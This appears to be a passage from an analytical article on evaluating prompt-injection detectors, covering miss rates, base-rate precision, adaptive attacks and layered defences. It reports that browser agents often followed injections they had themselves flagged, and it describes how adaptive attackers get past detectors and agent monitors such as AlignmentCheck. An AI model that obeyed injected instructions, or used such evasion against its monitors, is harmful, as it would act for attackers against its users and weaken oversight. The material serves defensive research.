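Not necessarily. The detection rate counts every attack a detector flags, including attacks that would have failed anyway. An attack does harm only if it gets past the detector, the protected model follows it, and the resulting action hurts someone. If the software drops everything the detector flags, then:

share of attacks that get through and work = (1 − detection rate) × success rate of the missed attacks

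Suppose one detector catches 80 of 100 attacks, and all 20 of the attacks it misses succeed. Another catches 60, and 10 of the 40 it misses succeed. The second detector has a lower detection rate but lets through half as many successful attacks.

### Do the missed attacks work?

Biswas measured this share, called the exploitable-miss rate, for three released detectors. The test used about 210 injections from BIPIA, each placed in an email or table. Sixty inserted scams or misinformation. The other 150 tried to change the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in another language. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, were asked to summarise every document with no other defence in place. A program or a language-model judge checked whether each attack had worked.

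Without a detector, 41% of the attacks worked on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model. The table splits the attacks by whether each detector caught them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Detector | Target model | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that worked | Exploitable-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 7B | 38% (31–46) | 46% (34–58) | 26% (20–32) |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3B | 43% (35–51) | 43% (31–55) | 29% (23–35) |
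| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7B | 44% (36–54) | 37% (27–46) | 25% (19–31) |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 3B | 41% (32–50) | 45% (34–56) | 23% (18–29) |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 7B | 42% (35–48) | 27% (0–55) | 40% (33–46) |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 3B | 44% (37–51) | 18% (0–45) | 42% (35–49) |

The attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked 38% to 44% of the time, and the attacks they caught worked 37% to 46% of the time. These rates don't show that the detectors are better at catching attacks that work, although the intervals are wide enough that a difference of ten points is possible. The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

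ProtectAI v2 flagged 32% of the attacks and 40% of the benign documents. It barely distinguished the two, so there was little reason to expect it to distinguish working attacks from failing ones. The 86M Prompt Guard 2 is a better test of whether detection rate predicts safety, since it flagged 44% of the attacks and 14.5% of the benign documents. It cut the share of attacks that worked on the 7B model from 41% to 25%. That 40% reduction is close to its 44% detection rate, so the detection rate was a fair guide here to how many working attacks it would stop.

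A successful attack isn't always harmful. The attacks that asked for emoji worked every time on both models, and Biswas calls that category the most dangerous. It is the most reliable, but a summary full of emoji does much less damage than one that recommends a scam.

### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

A model can also recognise an attack and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,175 web pages, most of them built around injections found on live websites. Fifteen language models first labelled each page as an attack or benign. In a separate run, each model carried out a user's task on the same page as a browser agent, and another model judged whether it had followed the injection.

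The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of those cases (74%), the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. The next table gives percentages for six of the models. The first column is calculated from their published accuracies, F1 scores and FPRs.

| Model | Attacked pages flagged | Benign pages flagged | Attacked pages flagged but followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
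| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 3.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 19.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 21.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 15.1 | 1.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are about equally good at recognising injections, but Sonnet 5 followed ten times as many injections after recognising them. A model's detection rate is therefore a poor predictor of how it behaves as an agent.

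These figures overstate the harm, because the judge counted any move towards the injected instruction, even a partial or unsuccessful one. The agents were also instructed to finish the job without pausing for confirmation. In a different test on 1,024 tasks, where an attack had to achieve its whole goal, the unmodified injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 2.05% of the time.

If the software had first asked each model to classify the page, and had dropped the flagged pages, it would have stopped about 74% of the injections that the models followed. The models could already recognise these attacks, but nothing in the task run used that ability. The software would also have blocked many benign pages, about one in five for Sonnet 5.

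### When attacks are rare

False alarms become the main problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 inputs contain 1,000 attacks. A detector that catches 70% of attacks at 1% FPR raises 700 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 6.5% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks:

precision = π × detection rate / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR]

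| Detection rate | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41.2% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would make the alarms about six times as reliable, whereas catching every attack would barely make them more reliable. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher restates it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) and complains that it is still unclear how low the false-positive rate has to be.

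Benchmarks rarely reproduce these conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 77% of attacks, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one.

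Precision also depends on the kind of benign input. At a 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% when the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were chosen to be difficult.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it with two models on recorded AgentDojo sessions.

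| Model running AlignmentCheck | Hijacked sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The version with the slightly lower detection rate has more than three times the precision. This advantage is uncertain, because the 95% interval around its 32.0% precision runs from 20% to 59%. It also didn't appear in a set of synthetic sessions, where the Sonnet version's precision was only 5.4%.

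Even after a detector is retrained on a benchmark, most of its alarms can be false when injections are rare. The best detector that *PIDS-Bench* trained on its own prompts has a precision of 89% when one prompt in 10 is an injection, 43% when one in 100 is, and 7% when one in 1,000 is.

Low precision can still be acceptable if false alarms do little harm. In the example with 1,000,000 inputs, the detector raises about 14 false alarms for every attack it catches. If only 41% of those attacks would have worked, as on Biswas's 7B model, it raises about 35 false alarms for every working attack it stops. This may be fine if each false alarm means the agent loses one of many web pages, but probably not if a person has to investigate every one.

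### Many inputs in one task

If a detector with a 1% false positive rate screens 20 inputs during an agent's task and its errors are independent, the chance that a false alarm stops the task is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 2%.

The errors probably aren't independent, because the inputs in one task often come from the same tool and have the same format. A detector that wrongly flags one bank record may well flag the next. In Biswas's tests, at a threshold where ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, it flagged 40% of benign documents. An agent that reads mostly such documents would hardly ever finish a long task.

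With an average FPR of 1% and 20 inputs per task, false alarms could stop anywhere from 1% of tasks, if they all fall in the same few tasks, to 20%, if no task has more than one. Independent errors would stop a share near the top of that range. Clustered errors therefore interrupt fewer tasks overall, but the same kinds of task fail repeatedly. Liu's replay of AgentDojo fits this pattern. PIGuard would have blocked about 60% of tasks, while independent errors at the same FPR could have blocked about 70%.

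Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one attack through. The attacker has to change something between attempts, since the detector would normally give the same text the same score each time.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who can change an attack after it fails can use every attack on a benchmark's fixed list and also try others. A capable attacker should therefore do at least as well as the benchmark, so the benchmark's detection rate is an upper bound on the rate against that attacker. Scoring a detector by its worst attack family gives a tighter bound, but it still covers only the attacks in the test.

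Retraining a detector on a fixed attack mix can raise the measured detection rate. But it fits the detector to existing attacks, and an attacker can then look for new ones that the retrained detector misses. Adding those to the training data helps against similar attacks, but the attacker can search again.

Carlini and Wagner showed this for images in 2017, when they studied ten detectors. One was the handwritten-digit detector that caught nearly every static attack and none of the adaptive ones. A second detector trained on attacked images failed in the same way. Against an informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

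Researchers later began testing their defences against adaptive attacks before publishing, but this often wasn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated or substantially weakened thirteen defences, almost all of which had been tested this way. They also found that training a model against a weak attack doesn't make it resistant to stronger ones.

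Defences for language models have had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

PIGuard has the same weakness. When *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to protect an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, none of the static attacks succeeded, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones did. PIGuard may still have missed some of the static attacks, because an attack can also fail when the model ignores it. In Liu's test, PIGuard missed about a quarter of the AgentDojo attacks at its native threshold.

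*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against PIGuard and two other defences that do well on static tests. The difference between the static and adaptive results is probably exaggerated, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40 that were chosen because they were vulnerable.

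Some detectors have held up better. *AlignSentinel* (2026), for example, reports that an adaptive attack raised its detector's miss rate only slightly. Such results are hard to interpret, because the attack may have been too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, describes adaptive attacks that failed because the attacking program got no useful feedback. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

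Training on a much wider variety of attacks can still help. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this led to more general improvements, and warns that a model trained on a limited set of handmade attacks may not resist new ones.

A higher miss rate doesn't always help the attacker, either. Biswas adapted 91 injections to each detector, which raised the 86M Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 59% to 99% but lowered the attacks' success rate on the 3B model from 38.5% to 15.4%. About 15% of the adapted attacks both evaded the detector and worked, compared with 23% in the earlier test of unmodified attacks. Adapting an attack to evade a detector can therefore make it less effective, but this doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker who kept whichever version worked would do at least as well as with the originals.

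### A detector as one layer among several

Defenders of detectors can reply that nobody should rely on one alone. A detector that stops 40% of working attacks is useful if other controls stop most of the rest and its false alarms aren't too disruptive. A detector can also be more useful than a low score on a static test suggests. PIShield, as released, was the weakest of three detectors on documents but let the fewest attacks succeed on live agent traffic.

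Chen and colleagues tested an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on the same 1,024 tasks with and without their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which replaced any flagged page with a notice. The attacker could revise each injection and try up to 64 times.

| | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
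| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Agent completes the task with no attack present | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but it reduced a persistent attacker's success rate by only a tenth. It was more useful against attackers with fewer attempts. Slowing an attacker down has some value, since each failed attempt gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. A team that faces only unmodified injections would gain less in absolute terms, because most of them fail even without the detector, and it would lose almost seven percentage points of ordinary task completion.

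Blocking a page can give the attacker what they want. Fourteen attacks in the experiment succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, including some that aimed to disrupt the task.

Other layers of defence can limit what happens after a detector misses an attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, defences that restrict the actions an agent can take generally held up better than those that try to recognise malicious text, although they need a clear statement of what the user wants. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways of protecting secrets held by a chatbot. The only one that survived used ordinary application code to check every reply before it reached the user, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A program can check fairly easily for a known secret, but many other kinds of harm have no fixed sign to check for.

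Multiplying the miss rates of several layers gives the combined miss rate only if their failures are independent. In that case, only 3% of attacks get past both a detector that misses 30% and a second control that misses 10%. But the same attacks may defeat both, and the combined miss rate could then be as high as 10%. An adaptive attacker will look for those attacks.

Safety also depends on where in the system the detector is used. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns impersonation on calls, recommends checking mainly at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. With 90% detection and a 1% FPR, about 48% of alarms are real if one interaction in 100 is an attack, but only about 8% if one in 1,000 is. False alarms are also easier to justify at high-value decisions, since calling back to confirm a large transfer is a small inconvenience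 compared with losing the money. An agent's developers could similarly reserve the strictest screening for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, so that false alarms interrupt the rest of the task less often.
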